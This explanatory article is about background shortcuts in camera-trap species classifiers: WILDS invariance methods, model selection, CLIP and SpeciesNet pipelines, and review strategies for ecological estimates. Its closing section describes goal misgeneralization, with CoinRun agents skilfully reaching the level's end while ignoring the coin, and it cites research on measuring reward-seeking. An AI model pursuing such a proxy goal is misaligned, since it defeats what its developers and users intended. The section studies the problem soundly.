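Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimization, minimises the average over all n images. Each site therefore counts in proportion to its number of images:

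minimise Σₛ (nₛ/n) Lₛ

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) minimises the loss at whichever training site is currently worst:

minimise maxₛ Lₛ

Group DRO can penalise a cue only if the cue fails somewhere in the training data, as the invented palm example shows. With only the palm site and the open site, the palm rule's error is 10% at each, so group DRO would choose it, just as ordinary training would. Suppose the training data also included a third, small site with palms, 10 porcupines and 90 reedbuck. The palm rule would then be wrong on 290 of 2,100 images (13.8%) and the animal rule on 15%, so ordinary training, if it simply counted errors, would still choose the palm rule. Group DRO would choose the animal rule, because the palm rule would be wrong on 90% of the images at the third site.

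CORAL (correlation alignment) works on the network's features, the list of numbers its last layers compute from an image before naming a species. It adds a penalty if these features have different averages μ or different covariances C at different sites:

minimise average loss + λ × average over pairs of sites s, t of (‖μₛ − μₜ‖² + ‖Cₛ − Cₜ‖²)

The covariances describe how the features vary together, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a feature responds to a leaning tree in one camera's view, its average is high at that camera and low elsewhere, so the penalty pushes the network to drop it.

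Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits the network into a part φ that computes features and a simple classifier w that turns them into species. It looks for features on which one classifier is the best possible at every site:

minimise Σₛ Lₛ(w, φ), where w also minimises Lₛ(w, φ) at each site s separately

If palms predict porcupines at one site and reedbuck at another, the best use of a palm feature differs between the two, so the feature violates the condition that the same classifier be optimal at every site. This condition is hard to enforce exactly in a large network, so in practice the method adds a penalty based on how much the loss at each site would change if the classifier were adjusted slightly for that site.

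### How they did

The WILDS team trained all of these on the iWildCam task, treating each camera as a site. They also tried giving every species equal weight in training.

| Method | Macro-F1, seen sites | Macro-F1, unseen sites | Accuracy, seen sites | Accuracy, unseen sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.0 | 31.0 | 75.7% | 71.6% |
| CORAL | 43.5 | 32.8 | 73.7% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 37.5 | 23.9 | 71.6% | 72.7% |
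| IRM | 22.4 | 15.1 | 59.9% | 59.8% |
| Equal weight for each species | 42.2 | 26.2 | 70.8% | 68.8% |

Only CORAL beat ordinary training on macro-F1 at unseen sites, by 1.8 points. The ordinary score had a standard deviation of 1.3 points over three training runs, so the lead may be due to chance. At the 32 validation cameras, which were also new to the networks, CORAL scored slightly lower than ordinary training, 37.0 against 37.4. Pasting animals onto other cameras' backgrounds later gained about six points with the same kind of network.

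A small gap between seen and unseen sites is a poor measure of success here. IRM had the smallest gap in macro-F1, 7.3 points, because it did badly at both kinds of site. CORAL, group DRO and IRM all seem to have almost closed the gap in accuracy, but two of them were much worse than ordinary training at recognising the full range of species at unseen sites.

### Why a changing species mix gets in the way

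These methods try to remove or even out differences between camera sites, but the sites differ in which animals live there as well as in scenery.

Suppose a network has a perfect quill feature, which is 1 for every porcupine and 0 for every reedbuck. Its average is 0.9 at the palm site and 0.1 at the open site, because porcupines make up 90% of the pictures at one and 10% at the other. CORAL would penalise this difference, although an ecologist would want the network to use this feature. The palm feature averages 1 at the palm site and 0 at the open site. Its penalty is therefore larger (1 against 0.64 for the squared difference in averages), but CORAL weakens both features.

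Comparing images only within a species, such as porcupines with porcupines, would solve this problem in principle, but most species have few or no images at any one camera. iWildCam has 182 classes and a median of 194 images per camera.

IRM has a related difficulty with blurred animals. If an animal's shape favours reedbuck 3 to 1, the correct odds are 3 to 1 for porcupine at the palm site, where porcupines are nine times as common as reedbuck. At the open site, where reedbuck are nine times as common as porcupines, the correct odds are 27 to 1 for reedbuck. A classifier that uses only the animal's shape cannot give both answers, so shape breaks IRM's condition even though it is real evidence about the animal.

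A classifier that combined shape and palms could meet IRM's condition by being optimal at both sites, because the palms indicate which species mix applies. IRM would then favour a classifier that uses the cue it was meant to remove. A third site with palms and mostly reedbuck would rule out that solution, but a classifier using shape alone would still fail the condition unless the animals were clear enough to identify with near certainty.

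In group DRO, the worst site may be a camera with dark pictures, rare species or bad labels, rather than one where a background cue misleads the network. Bad labels include species names on frames taken after the animal had left. The number of images per camera ranged from 1 to 8,494, so the worst site could in principle be a camera with a single mislabelled picture.

Some of the failure may be due to the implementation. The training code for all three methods sampled cameras equally, regardless of how many pictures each had. For CORAL and IRM, this changes the objective even before any penalty is added. The WILDS team suspects that IRM did especially badly because its penalty, which should never be negative, can come out negative when estimated from a few images at a small site, and training would then reward the network for noise.

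Group DRO did help on another WILDS task, detecting toxic comments, where it raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 56% to 70%. The test groups in that task also appeared in training, whereas a new camera is a group the method has never optimised for. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* found that methods using unlabelled pictures, which might have helped with new cameras, also had limited success across the benchmark.

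### Choosing the final model

Every training method has settings, such as the strength of a penalty, and researchers usually train many versions and keep one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, showed that the rule for choosing this version can decide which method looks best. They compared nine methods on seven collections of images, one of them made from the Caltech sites, and trained 45,900 networks in all. For each method and test site, they trained 20 versions with random settings and chose among them by three rules:

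- The version with the best score on spare images from the training sites.
- The settings with the best average score when each training site in turn was left out of training and used as a test.
- The version with the best score on spare images from the test site itself.

The table gives the resulting accuracy on the Caltech data, averaged over test sites.

| Rule for choosing the version | Ordinary training | IRM | Group DRO | CORAL |
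|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare images from training sites | 47.2% | **47.9%** | 47.0% | 46.4% |
| Leaving out one training site at a time | 46.2% | 44.0% | 42.5% | **48.1%** |
| Spare images from the test site | 52.7% | 50.9% | **53.1%** | 52.6% |

Each of the three special methods ranks first under one rule, and ordinary training ranks second under every rule. Most of the leads are within the margin of error.

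Changing the selection rule improved ordinary training more than most changes of method did. Its accuracy rose by 5.5 points when the test site guided the choice, while the nine methods differed by only 3.2 points under the first rule. Comparing methods under different rules could therefore make a worse method look better. A team that tuned IRM on the test site (50.9%) but took its ordinary baseline from the first rule (47.2%) would report a gain of 3.7 points, although IRM scores 1.8 points below ordinary training when the test site guides the choice for both.

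Choosing a version of a model by its score at the test site can improve accuracy there without improving it elsewhere. Suppose 20 versions each average 50% accuracy across sites, with a standard deviation of 3 points from site to site. The version that does best at the test site will score about 55.6% there but, on average, only 50% at the next new site. Once a site's score has been used to choose a version, that score no longer estimates accuracy at an unseen site, even if none of the site's pictures were used to adjust the network's weights.

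Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that every method come with its own rule for choosing the final version, and that researchers clearly label any result that used the test site. On average over the seven collections, no alternative beat ordinary training by more than about a point under the same selection rule, but they don't claim that none ever could.

WILDS deals with the problem by using validation cameras that are in neither the training nor the test set. When the team used these cameras to choose settings for ordinary training, macro-F1 at the test sites was 31.0, compared with 29.8 when they used validation images from the training cameras. This 1.2-point difference is two thirds as large as CORAL's apparent lead.

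Choosing a model version by its score on separate validation cameras is still unreliable. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* found only a weak correlation between validation and test scores on iWildCam, so the version that does best on the 32 validation cameras may not do best on the 48 test cameras. Teams have also been comparing methods on the same 48 test cameras for years. If they publish mainly the ideas that raise this score, the published methods will gradually become tailored to those cameras.

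### Larger networks and image-text models

Scores on the WILDS task improved a great deal after 2021. Most of the leading entries used CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists similar for a picture and its caption and dissimilar for mismatched pairs. CLIP can then classify a picture without further training by comparing its list with the lists for phrases such as "a photo of a porcupine" and picking the closest.

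By 2023, the public leaderboard and the best reported result looked like this, with the original WILDS baseline for comparison:

| Network and training | Macro-F1, seen sites | Macro-F1, unseen sites |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| PNASNet, ordinary training | 52.8 | 38.5 |
| Large CLIP model, ordinary training | 55.8 | 41.4 |
| Combination of over 70 large CLIP models | 57.6 | 43.3 |
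| Large CLIP model, trained further on matching pictures to captions | 59.9 | 46.0 |

None of these entries penalised differences between cameras. The best one scored almost as well at unseen sites as the original baseline had at seen sites. The gap between seen and unseen sites shrank only from 16.0 to 13.9 points, so most of the progress came from recognising animals better at both.

Broader pretraining accounted for part of the 15-point gain at unseen sites, but half of the gain had already come with PNASNet, a larger network without CLIP's image-text training. Methods that trained directly for invariance contributed very little by comparison.

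Vyskočil and Picek (2024), in *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, give another reason not to credit pretraining alone. They trained several newer networks on whole Caltech images. ConvNeXt, pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, was 84.9% accurate at seen sites and 36.2% at unseen ones. EfficientViT-L3, pretrained on the smaller version, scored 83.5% and 60.4%. The design of the network may matter more than the breadth of its pretraining. However, the unseen-site scores come from the Caltech validation set, which has only one unseen camera, so the ranking could change at a different camera.

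Cropping raised EfficientViT-L3's unseen-site accuracy to 76.9%. When Vyskočil and Picek also blanked out the background left inside the crop, accuracy fell to 74.2%, possibly because the program that outlined the animals worked poorly on small ones and on infrared pictures.

#### Keeping what pretraining taught

*Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Domain Generalization* (2023) found that CLIP, without further training, did not match trained image networks on WILDS data. Training it on camera-trap pictures (fine-tuning) helps, but can also make it lose some of the general knowledge that made it useful in new places.

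Recent methods therefore limit how much fine-tuning can change the network. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) restricts changes in the network's outputs and tests this on four CLIP models. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) train a sparse autoencoder to break CLIP's representation of a picture into features that people can often recognise, such as "ladder" or "red paint". They then penalise fine-tuning for switching on features that the original model did not use for that picture. They report that this matches or beats the best earlier methods on ImageNet and on related datasets that test a model under changed conditions.

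This penalty protects existing features whether or not they are the right ones. CLIP very likely already has a feature for palms, and fine-tuning could give that feature more weight in every picture where it is active without incurring a penalty for adding a feature. The approach should help most against cues that the network would have to learn from scratch, such as the look of one camera.

#### From the Serengeti to the American Southwest

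*WildIng*, a paper from January 2026, tested the largest change of location in this line of work. It trained models on cropped Serengeti images and tested them on cropped Caltech images. CLIP with an adapter, a small set of extra trainable layers, was 84.8% accurate on the Serengeti images and 16.2% accurate on images from the Caltech study's unseen sites.

WildIng, the model they propose, adds text in two places. ChatGPT writes several descriptions of each species, and a second model, LLaVA, describes the animal in each picture. The program scores each species by

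score = α × (match between picture and species description) + (1 − α) × (match between LLaVA's description and species description)

with α set to 0.5 for this test. The idea is that "a stout body and short legs" describes a badger equally well in any landscape. Training adjusts only a small network that processes LLaVA's descriptions.

| Model | Extra training | Accuracy on Caltech "unseen-site" images |
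|---|---|---|
| CLIP with adapter | Serengeti | 16.2% |
| CLIP | None | 34.7% |
| Long-CLIP, on which WildIng builds | None | 37.6% |
| Long-CLIP with ChatGPT's species descriptions | None | 39.1% |
| WildIng | Serengeti | 40.0% |

WildIng recovered 23.8 of the 68.6 points that CLIP with an adapter had lost, or about 35%. But plain CLIP, with no Serengeti training, scored 18.5 points higher than the adapter version, so much of the loss came from the Serengeti training. The trained part of WildIng added less than a point to Long-CLIP's score with the same species descriptions, and WildIng's score varied by about 1.9 points between runs.

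The quality of those descriptions mattered far more. With text from three other language models, WildIng's accuracy was only 20% to 23%. This comparison used the Caltech test images, so if it guided the choice of ChatGPT, the 40.0% has the same weakness as any score from a site used to select the model.

Backgrounds also seem unlikely to explain most of the 68.6 points. Both sets of images were crops, and the list of species changed from 46 classes to 16, many of them new to the adapter.

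The untuned models also provide a check on the original Caltech gap. CLIP had not been trained on images from either group of Caltech cameras, yet it scored 39.1% on the "seen-site" images and 34.7% on the "unseen-site" ones. The unseen-site images therefore seem somewhat harder for reasons unrelated to which cameras supplied the training data. The gap was 10.4 points for CLIP with an adapter trained on Caltech images, so this difference in difficulty could account for a substantial part of it.

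Training on local images also helped far more than WildIng's text did. CLIP with an adapter reached 69.1% at the unseen sites after training on 12,313 images from the Caltech training cameras, about a nineteenth as many as in the Serengeti set.

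## SpeciesNet and the checks ecologists run today

The pipeline ecologists usually run today doesn't penalise a network for using the site as a cue. A detector such as MegaDetector draws boxes around animals, a classifier such as Google's SpeciesNet names the species, and people review some of the output. Beery and colleagues proposed this arrangement in 2019. At Idaho's wildlife agency, people could skip roughly 80% of the images because the detector made no confident detections in them.

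### How SpeciesNet reaches an answer

In 2025, Google released SpeciesNet for anyone to download. According to *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026), the model was trained on more than 65 million images, covers 2,498 categories, and can process about 30,000 images a day on a standard laptop. The Idaho agency now uses it for a first pass, and people verify the results.

According to its documentation, Google's *SpeciesNet* combines a detector, MegaDetector, with a species classifier. MegaDetector draws boxes around animals, people and vehicles. In the standard version, the classifier then processes only the box with the highest confidence and scores its five most likely labels. A set of rules turns the boxes and scores into one answer for the image. If the classifier's top label is "blank" and the detector has very little confidence that an animal is present, the answer is "blank".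 The answer is also "blank" whenever the classifier's score for that label is above 0.99, regardless of the detector's output. The program can also apply a geographic filter.

If no species scores high enough, the program reports a broader group instead. Suppose the classifier gives impala 0.40, kudu 0.30 and buffalo 0.15. No single score is high enough, but all three species are in the bovid family and their scores add up to 0.85, so the program returns "bovidae family".

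Birch and Morris report SpeciesNet's results on whole camera-trap projects that Google kept out of training. In *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, Fergus ran SpeciesNet on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi.

| Result | Google's held-out projects | Kenya, Namibia and Malawi |
|---|---|---|
| Images in which the detector found the animal | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| Images that received a species name | 83% | 57% |
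| Species names that were correct | 94.5% | 93.6% |
| Images with the correct species name | about 78% | 53% |

The detector did almost as well on the African images, and SpeciesNet's species names were about as reliable, but it gave far fewer of them. For 31.7% of the African images, it returned a label that was correct but too broad, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. A ranger waiting for a buffalo alert would not get one, but a person reviewing the output could see that the image still needed a species name. SpeciesNet gave a wrong broad label, such as the deer family for an African antelope, to only 7.8% of images.

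The overall figures are not strictly comparable. Fergus used at most 1,000 images per species from each survey, so rare species counted for more than they would in ordinary use. Accuracy also differed greatly between countries, which the average doesn't show. SpeciesNet named the correct species in only 34.2% of the Malawian images.

DeepFaune-SSA, which pairs MegaDetector with a classifier trained on 52,292 African images, was right on 90.1% of the images from the three countries, so most of them could be identified. It had no training data from those countries, but its task was easier because it had 33 taxa to choose from instead of more than 2,000 labels. Its accuracy was similar in desert, savanna and woodland (89% to 91%), which Fergus takes as a sign that the model doesn't rely on the backgrounds of any one habitat. That is reasonable, but the model may still use cues from particular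 cameras within a habitat.

### The detector's silent misses

Like the Caltech detectors, MegaDetector doesn't have to tell species apart, so a link between species and scenery doesn't help it. It was also trained on millions of images from many projects. Fergus compared this arrangement with two YOLO models, which find and name animals in a single step and were trained on the same regional data as DeepFaune-SSA. Both YOLO models missed the animal in about a quarter of the images, compared with 1.6% for the version of MegaDetector in DeepFaune-SSA. When the YOLO models did find an animal, they named it correctly 72% of the time.

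Only the regional training data was equal in this comparison, although Fergus describes it as a comparison of architectures with the training data held equal. MegaDetector, which finds the animals, was trained on a separate and much larger dataset, so the advantage may come from more varied data as much as from splitting the task in two.

The drawback of the split is that the classifier can't recover most of what the detector loses. The share of animals that the whole pipeline names correctly is

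pipeline recall = share of animals detected × share of detected animals named correctly

In Borneo, MegaDetector missed 18% of pangolin images. If a classifier correctly identified the pangolin in 90% of the remaining images, the pipeline's recall would be 0.82 × 0.90, or about 74%, but a team that tested the classifier only on crops would report 90%.

The missed images usually go into the "empty" pile, which people hope not to have to check. *MammAlps* (2025), a study of wildlife videos from the Swiss Alps, began with 3,794 recordings. The team treated those without at least two reasonably confident detections as false triggers, which left 1,961. Even in these, the detector often lost animals, for instance when something hid them for a long time. If it had missed every animal in a video, the first step would have removed that video.

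A software fault can produce the same output as an empty scene. An early version of Fergus's alert system opened a picture one second into a 40-second upload, found no animal in the incomplete file, and sent no alert.

Some versions of SpeciesNet can still identify an animal that the detector missed. If the detector finds no box, the classifier runs on the full image, as Sharma and Zhao (2026) explain in *Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet*. The input then includes the background again, although the classifier is meant for crops. In the Borneo study, crop-trained classifiers did much worse on whole images, so these predictions are worth checking separately.

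The standard program can also miss a species because it processes only the most confident box. If a porcupine walks behind a zebra, the program may label only the zebra. For projects with many mixed-species images, Google recommends a different script that classifies every box.

False detections are easier to notice. In Idaho, the detector mistook branches and rocks for animals, and Beery and colleagues reduced these errors by removing boxes that stayed in the same position for many frames. This could also remove boxes around an animal sleeping in front of the camera.

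A miss rate measured with one version of the detector may not hold for another. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) used MegaDetector v1000 Redwood because Microsoft's version 6 did worse on the team's own test. Fergus used version 6 on different images, and it detected 98.4% of the animals, so both results can be right.

### Crops and whole images at Google's scale

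The classifier in SpeciesNet grew out of *To crop or not to crop* (2024), in which Tomer Gadot and colleagues tested whether a classifier does better on crops from a general detector than on whole images. On a very large image collection in which a few species are common and many are rare, cropping improved macro-F1 by around 25%. The improvement was similar on a large public dataset and on a smaller public benchmark.

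If the 25% is relative, a whole-image score of 0.60 would become 0.75. That gain is substantial but smaller than the one in Borneo, where cropping raised F1 at new cameras from 0.47 to 0.77. Cropping may have helped less here because a collection drawn from many projects already shows most common species against many backgrounds. The species and networks also differed.

As in the Caltech experiments, part of the gain from cropping probably comes from the closer view of the animal. Gadot and colleagues note that small animals remain hard to classify, and a closer view should help with these at any camera. Comparing the gain at familiar and unfamiliar projects would help separate this effect from that of removing scenery. Google distributes both crop and whole-image versions of SpeciesNet, so a project with labelled pictures from new cameras could run both to find the cameras and species for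 which cropping helps most.

### From image labels to ecological results

Ecologists use camera-trap pictures to learn things such as how many species use a site or whether zebras avoid roads, and they rarely need every animal in every picture identified to do so. A classifier's accuracy does not reliably predict whether its labels will lead to correct answers to such questions.

In *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2026) compared species richness, occupancy and daily activity calculated from experts' labels with the same measures calculated from a classifier's labels. They had 82,300 labelled images from 176 cameras in the Maasai Mara, a Kenyan savanna, and 40,308 from 148 cameras in and around Bardia National Park, a dry forest in Nepal. They also trained classifiers with 1% to 50% of the training labels deliberately wrong,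 and with as little as 1% of the training data.

Species richness, the number of species recorded at each camera, was the most robust measure. It stayed close to the experts' figures with up to 10% wrong labels or half the training data. As with occupancy, one correct label per camera is enough for a species to be counted. Errors can also cancel out. If the classifier misses an eland and reports a topi that wasn't there, the camera's species count is still right, although its species list is wrong.

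Occupancy was less dependable. In Kenya, the team looked at whether each species was more common away from human settlements, and in Nepal, whether each was more common inside the national park. The experts' labels showed an effect for some species.

| Species | Training images | Effect in the experts' labels | Same effect in the classifiers' labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 4,424 | Higher far from settlements | Yes, consistently |
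| Elephant | 549 | Higher far from settlements | Yes, consistently |
| Topi | 1,440 | Higher far from settlements | Sometimes |
| Eland | 407 | Higher far from settlements | No |
| Chital | 8,715 | Higher in the park | Yes, consistently |
| Grey langur | 391 | Higher in the park | Yes, consistently |
| Sambar | 265 | Higher in the park | Sometimes |
| Nilgai | 185 | Higher outside the park | Never |

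The number of training images explains only part of this. Results were more reliable for grey langurs, with 391 images, than for topi, with 1,440, probably because a monkey is hard to confuse with the other species on the Nepalese list, while a topi is one of several antelopes on the Kenyan one.

The classifiers' labels also produced effects that the experts' labels did not support. In many runs, hippopotamuses seemed to prefer sites far from settlements. Grant's gazelles also seemed to respond to settlements, and the team suspects the classifiers confused them with the far more numerous Thomson's gazelles.

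For sambar, the ordinary classifier missed the effect, but some classifiers with much worse training data recovered it. Bevan and colleagues found that the worse classifiers increasingly labelled other species as sambar, and these false records happened to produce the right pattern. A model's labels can therefore give the same ecological answer as an expert's for the wrong reason.

They drew two curves of when each species was active during the day and night, and measured how much the curves overlapped, where 1 is a perfect match. Most species scored between 0.8 and 1 with the ordinary classifiers. When the training data got worse, the curves mainly showed too much daytime activity. Activity estimates depended more on the classifier's accuracy than occupancy estimates did, which makes sense because an activity curve needs many correct records spread over the day and night.

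These results are probably better than a new project should expect. The team divided the images by date, so the same cameras supplied both training and test images, and any background cues would have helped the classifier. People had drawn the boxes around the animals, so the results don't include animals that a detector would have missed. The team also left out species with fewer than 20 expert labels in the test set, and some others dropped out because the classifier found too few of them. The study is good evidence about how ordinary labelling errors affect ecological results, but it doesn't test how a classifier performs at a new site.

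Thornton and colleagues used a complete pipeline in the comparison described by The Applied Ecologist. Washington State Magazine's *AI Cuts Wildlife Tracking Time from Months to Days* (2026) reports that the team ran SpeciesNet without any human review on images from Washington state, Glacier National Park in Montana and the Maya Biosphere Reserve in Guatemala. The resulting conclusions about where animals live and what influences this agreed with those from expert labels in roughly 85–90% of cases. Processing took days instead of the usual six or seven months.

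That result from real surveys is encouraging, but the study covered only a small subset of the species that cameras record, and rare or easily confused species remained a problem. In a new project, 10–15% of the conclusions may differ, and ecologists can't tell which from the AI labels alone.

### Which images should people review?

A project that can't review every image has to choose which ones to review. In *Which camera-trap images to review?*, Tabak (2026), who also led the MLWIC2 tests, simulated different ways of choosing, using four fully labelled surveys from the United States, South Africa and Malawi. Tabak compared each partial review's occupancy estimates with those from a full review and averaged the absolute differences across species. For example, if a full review gives 0.50 for one species and 0.30 for another, and a partial review gives 0.44 and 0.40, the errors are 0.06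 and 0.10 and the mean is 0.08.

| Labels used | Mean error in occupancy |
|---|---|
| SpeciesNet alone, surveys with familiar fauna | 0.06 to 0.12 |
| SpeciesNet alone, Malawi | 0.24 |
| Random 25% of images reviewed | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| Two-step review of 15% to 27% of images | 0.04 or less |

SpeciesNet also missed two species, Canada lynx and nyala. Averaging errors across species can hide such a failure. Suppose a survey has ten species, nine of them with an error of 0.05, and a full review puts lynx occupancy at 0.10. If the classifier never finds a lynx, the lynx estimate is zero, an error of 0.10, but the mean error is only 0.055. Projects should check each species separately, especially if a rare one is the reason for the survey.

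Reviewing a quarter of the images did worse than trusting SpeciesNet on the familiar surveys because Tabak counted only reviewed images as detections in that test and discarded the rest. If a fox passes a camera twice in a week, a random 25% sample of visits includes at least one of those passes only 44% of the time.

#### Confirming one record per species, site and week

Occupancy models use data on whether each species appeared at each site in each period of a survey. In Tabak's study, the unit is a species-site-week, such as foxes at camera 12 in the first week of June. One confirmed fox picture establishes that foxes were there that week, so further fox pictures from that camera and week add nothing to the estimate.

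In the first step of the two-step review, people look at two capture events (groups of pictures taken together) from every camera. In the second, they work in rounds. For each combination of species, site and week that the computer has predicted but nobody has confirmed, they review the prediction with the highest confidence. After each round, the project retrains a model for its own species on the new labels, which changes the predictions for the next round.

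At first, reviewers confirmed 0.6 to 1.0 new species-site-weeks per event. Once they had confirmed 92–98% of the species-site-weeks, that rate fell below 0.2. Tabak recommends stopping when a round of review confirms fewer than one new species-site-week per five events. To plan the work, a project can expect to review about 1.5 events for each species-site-week that the first step shows, or about 600 events if that step shows 400.

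At the stopping point the mean error was 0.04 or less, and the estimates included the lynx that SpeciesNet had missed. Retraining probably explains why the lynx were included, since a local model can start to suggest lynx once people have labelled a few. In simulations by Santoro and colleagues, false records damaged occupancy estimates far more than missed ones did. The low error also fits that result, because in the two-step review a person has looked at every record that counts.

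#### Why uncertain images were a poor choice

Reviewing the least certain images first did little better than reviewing images at random. Machine-learning researchers often choose such images to improve a classifier with few labels (active learning), but a label that improves the classifier may add no new information to the occupancy model.

Suppose a camera records 30 visits by deer and one by a fox in a week, and the eight pictures with the lowest classifier confidence all show blurred deer. Reviewing those eight confirms at most one species-site-week. Reviewing just two pictures, the clearest of a deer and the clearest of the fox, confirms two.

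The method suits occupancy and similar questions. It wouldn't work for an activity study, because the confirmed pictures are the ones that were easiest for the classifier, and these may have been taken mostly in daylight. Tabak's simulated reviewers also always gave the survey's recorded label, whereas real reviewers make mistakes.

### A check for each new project

These studies support checking a classifier on a project's own cameras, even if it did well elsewhere. Jeon and colleagues found that BioCLIP 2, without local training, was over 90% accurate at 161 of their 546 cameras and between 50% and 80% accurate at another 162. How to predict which group a new camera will fall into is still an open question. A reasonable local check would go as follows:

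1. Draw a random sample of capture events from every new camera, by day and by night. Include events that the detector marked as empty, and have people label the sample without seeing the computer's answers.
2. Run the whole pipeline on the sample. Count missed and false records for each species, and count the detector's misses separately from the classifier's mistakes.
3. Compare these errors between sites and between habitats, particularly along any gradient the survey is meant to study.
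4. Calculate the quantity of interest from both sets of labels, and confirm the individual detections that the final estimate depends on. For occupancy, this can be one per species-site-week.
5. Repeat the check when the vegetation changes, someone moves a camera, or the project updates its software.

People choose the confirmed detections in the fourth step because the computer gives them high confidence scores, so their error rate will usually be lower than in the rest of the survey. They are therefore not interchangeable with the random sample in the first step.

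A small sample from one site can reveal only large failures. If a classifier gets 16 of 20 events right, its true accuracy there could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Pooling sites within a habitat narrows the range, but events from one camera tend to share the same problems, so 200 events from ten cameras give a less precise estimate than 200 from a hundred. Fergus allowed for this by repeatedly drawing whole cameras at random, with replacement, and recalculating the accuracy each time. The spread of the results reflects how much cameras differ. One of the three surveys had no camera identifiers, so for that survey he drew whole image sequences.

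Checking the "empty" pile takes a larger sample than people might expect. If the pile holds 70,000 images and a random sample of 300 contains no animals, up to 1% of the pile, or 700 images, could still contain them. Missing those images would hardly affect a survey of deer, but they could include every image of a rare species such as the pangolin.

### Errors that would get through

Confident mistakes in unreviewed images are the hardest to catch. In the Caltech study, a classifier labelled a bobcat "cat" with a confidence of 0.82. With Tabak's method, a reviewer would normally open that picture to confirm the cat, and would see the mistake. But if a real cat passed the same camera that week and its picture scored higher, the reviewer would confirm the cat from that picture and leave the bobcat's unopened. The estimate would then be missing the bobcat's record for that site and week.

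The first sample can also miss rare species. If lynx visit only one camera and account for five of its 100 events, a reviewer who checks two random events there has about a 10% chance of finding one. If SpeciesNet doesn't suggest lynx either, reviewers will have no lynx suggestions to confirm in the later rounds.

These checks also rely on human labels, which can be wrong. At Doñana, Santoro and colleagues found that volunteers usually labeled species correctly but often missed some species, and that both volunteers and AI did worse on night images. In Idaho, the detector found animals in dark images that reviewers would have missed without brightening the images. If reviewers and the AI both miss an animal, the check counts that as agreement.

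A local check also can't show why a classifier is right. A classifier that uses palms to identify porcupines will pass until the two stop appearing together at the project's cameras. If the project checks once a year, it may collect up to a year of wrong labels before anyone finds out. Testing the classifier on images of animals pasted onto empty frames from the project's other cameras could reveal the problem earlier.

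## What the record shows about proxy objectives in other AI systems

When a classifier that uses palms to identify porcupines fails, it only produces a wrong label. Other AI systems choose actions, and training can lead them to pursue a proxy for the intended goal, much as it can lead a classifier to rely on a proxy for an animal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization when the system keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The best-known example comes from a simple video game.

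### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, CoinRun, to test how well trained agents handle new levels. An agent here is a program that controls the game's character. In reinforcement learning, it tries out actions, and training makes those that led to a reward more likely. The character starts at the far left, and a coin lies at the far right behind fixed and moving obstacles. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character dies, gets the coin or reaches 1,000 time steps.

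Software generates each level from a number, so researchers can test an agent on as many unseen levels as they like. This resembles testing a classifier at held-out sites, and neither test can detect a proxy that still coincides with the target. In the original game the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that heads for the right-hand end does as well on unseen levels as one that heads for the coin. Likewise, the palm rule did well at an invented new site where palms and porcupines again occurred together.

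In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on game levels with a coin always at the right-hand end. To separate the aim of getting the coin from that of reaching the end, they then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still got past the obstacles to the end of the level but missed coins along the way. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that the agent typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level.

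In the training levels, going to the coin and going to the end required the same moves and earned the agent the same reward, so further training on those levels would not have favoured one aim over the other.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in a larger share of the training levels, the agents failed less often. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, and it could collect coins anywhere. Training therefore didn't have to cover every position in the test, as long as it included enough levels in which running to the end wasn't the same as reaching the coin.

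*CoinRun* (2023) describes another remedy. The agent kept learning on the test levels, where it received no reward information, and then pursued the coin. This is a little like using unlabelled empty frames to adapt a classifier to a new camera.

### The agent and the classifier compared

| Step | CoinRun agent | Classifier that uses the background |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | Collect the coin | Name the species from the animal |
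| Proxy | Reach the right-hand end | Name the species from the scene |
| Link in training | The coin is always at the end | Each scene has its own mix of species |
| Test that misses the proxy | New levels with the coin at the end | Random split, or new sites with the same link |
| Test that separates the two | Move the coin | Put the same animal in front of another scene |
| Typical failure | Skilful run past the coin | Confident label that suits the scene |

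The link was perfect in CoinRun, but 10% of the training images in the invented palm case broke it. If 10% of CoinRun's training levels had also broken the link, and an agent running right happened to touch the coin in half of those, it would have collected the coin in 95% of levels. A skilled agent that looked for the coin would have collected it in nearly all of them, so training would have favoured looking for the coin.

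Training with the same share of exceptions did not remove the palm rule, because that rule was right 90% of the time and the animal rule only 85%. The animal rule was less reliable because a reedbuck may be blurred or half hidden, while a coin is easy to see. The number of exceptions that training needs therefore depends on both how often the proxy fails and how well the intended rule can work.

### Is the classifier a case of goal misgeneralization?

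The main argument for saying yes is that the training data can leave open which rule a model learns. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues called this general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training conditions but behave differently in use. Even models that differ only in the random numbers used in training can differ in this way. The CoinRun agent fits this description exactly. A camera-trap classifier fits it whenever a rule based on the scene and a rule based on the animal score about the same at the training sites.

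*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) also groups an agent with a classifier, citing the CoinRun agent and the pneumonia network that recognised hospitals as systems that produce right outputs for wrong reasons. The comparison supports treating the two failures as similar, but it doesn't make the pneumonia network's proxy a goal.

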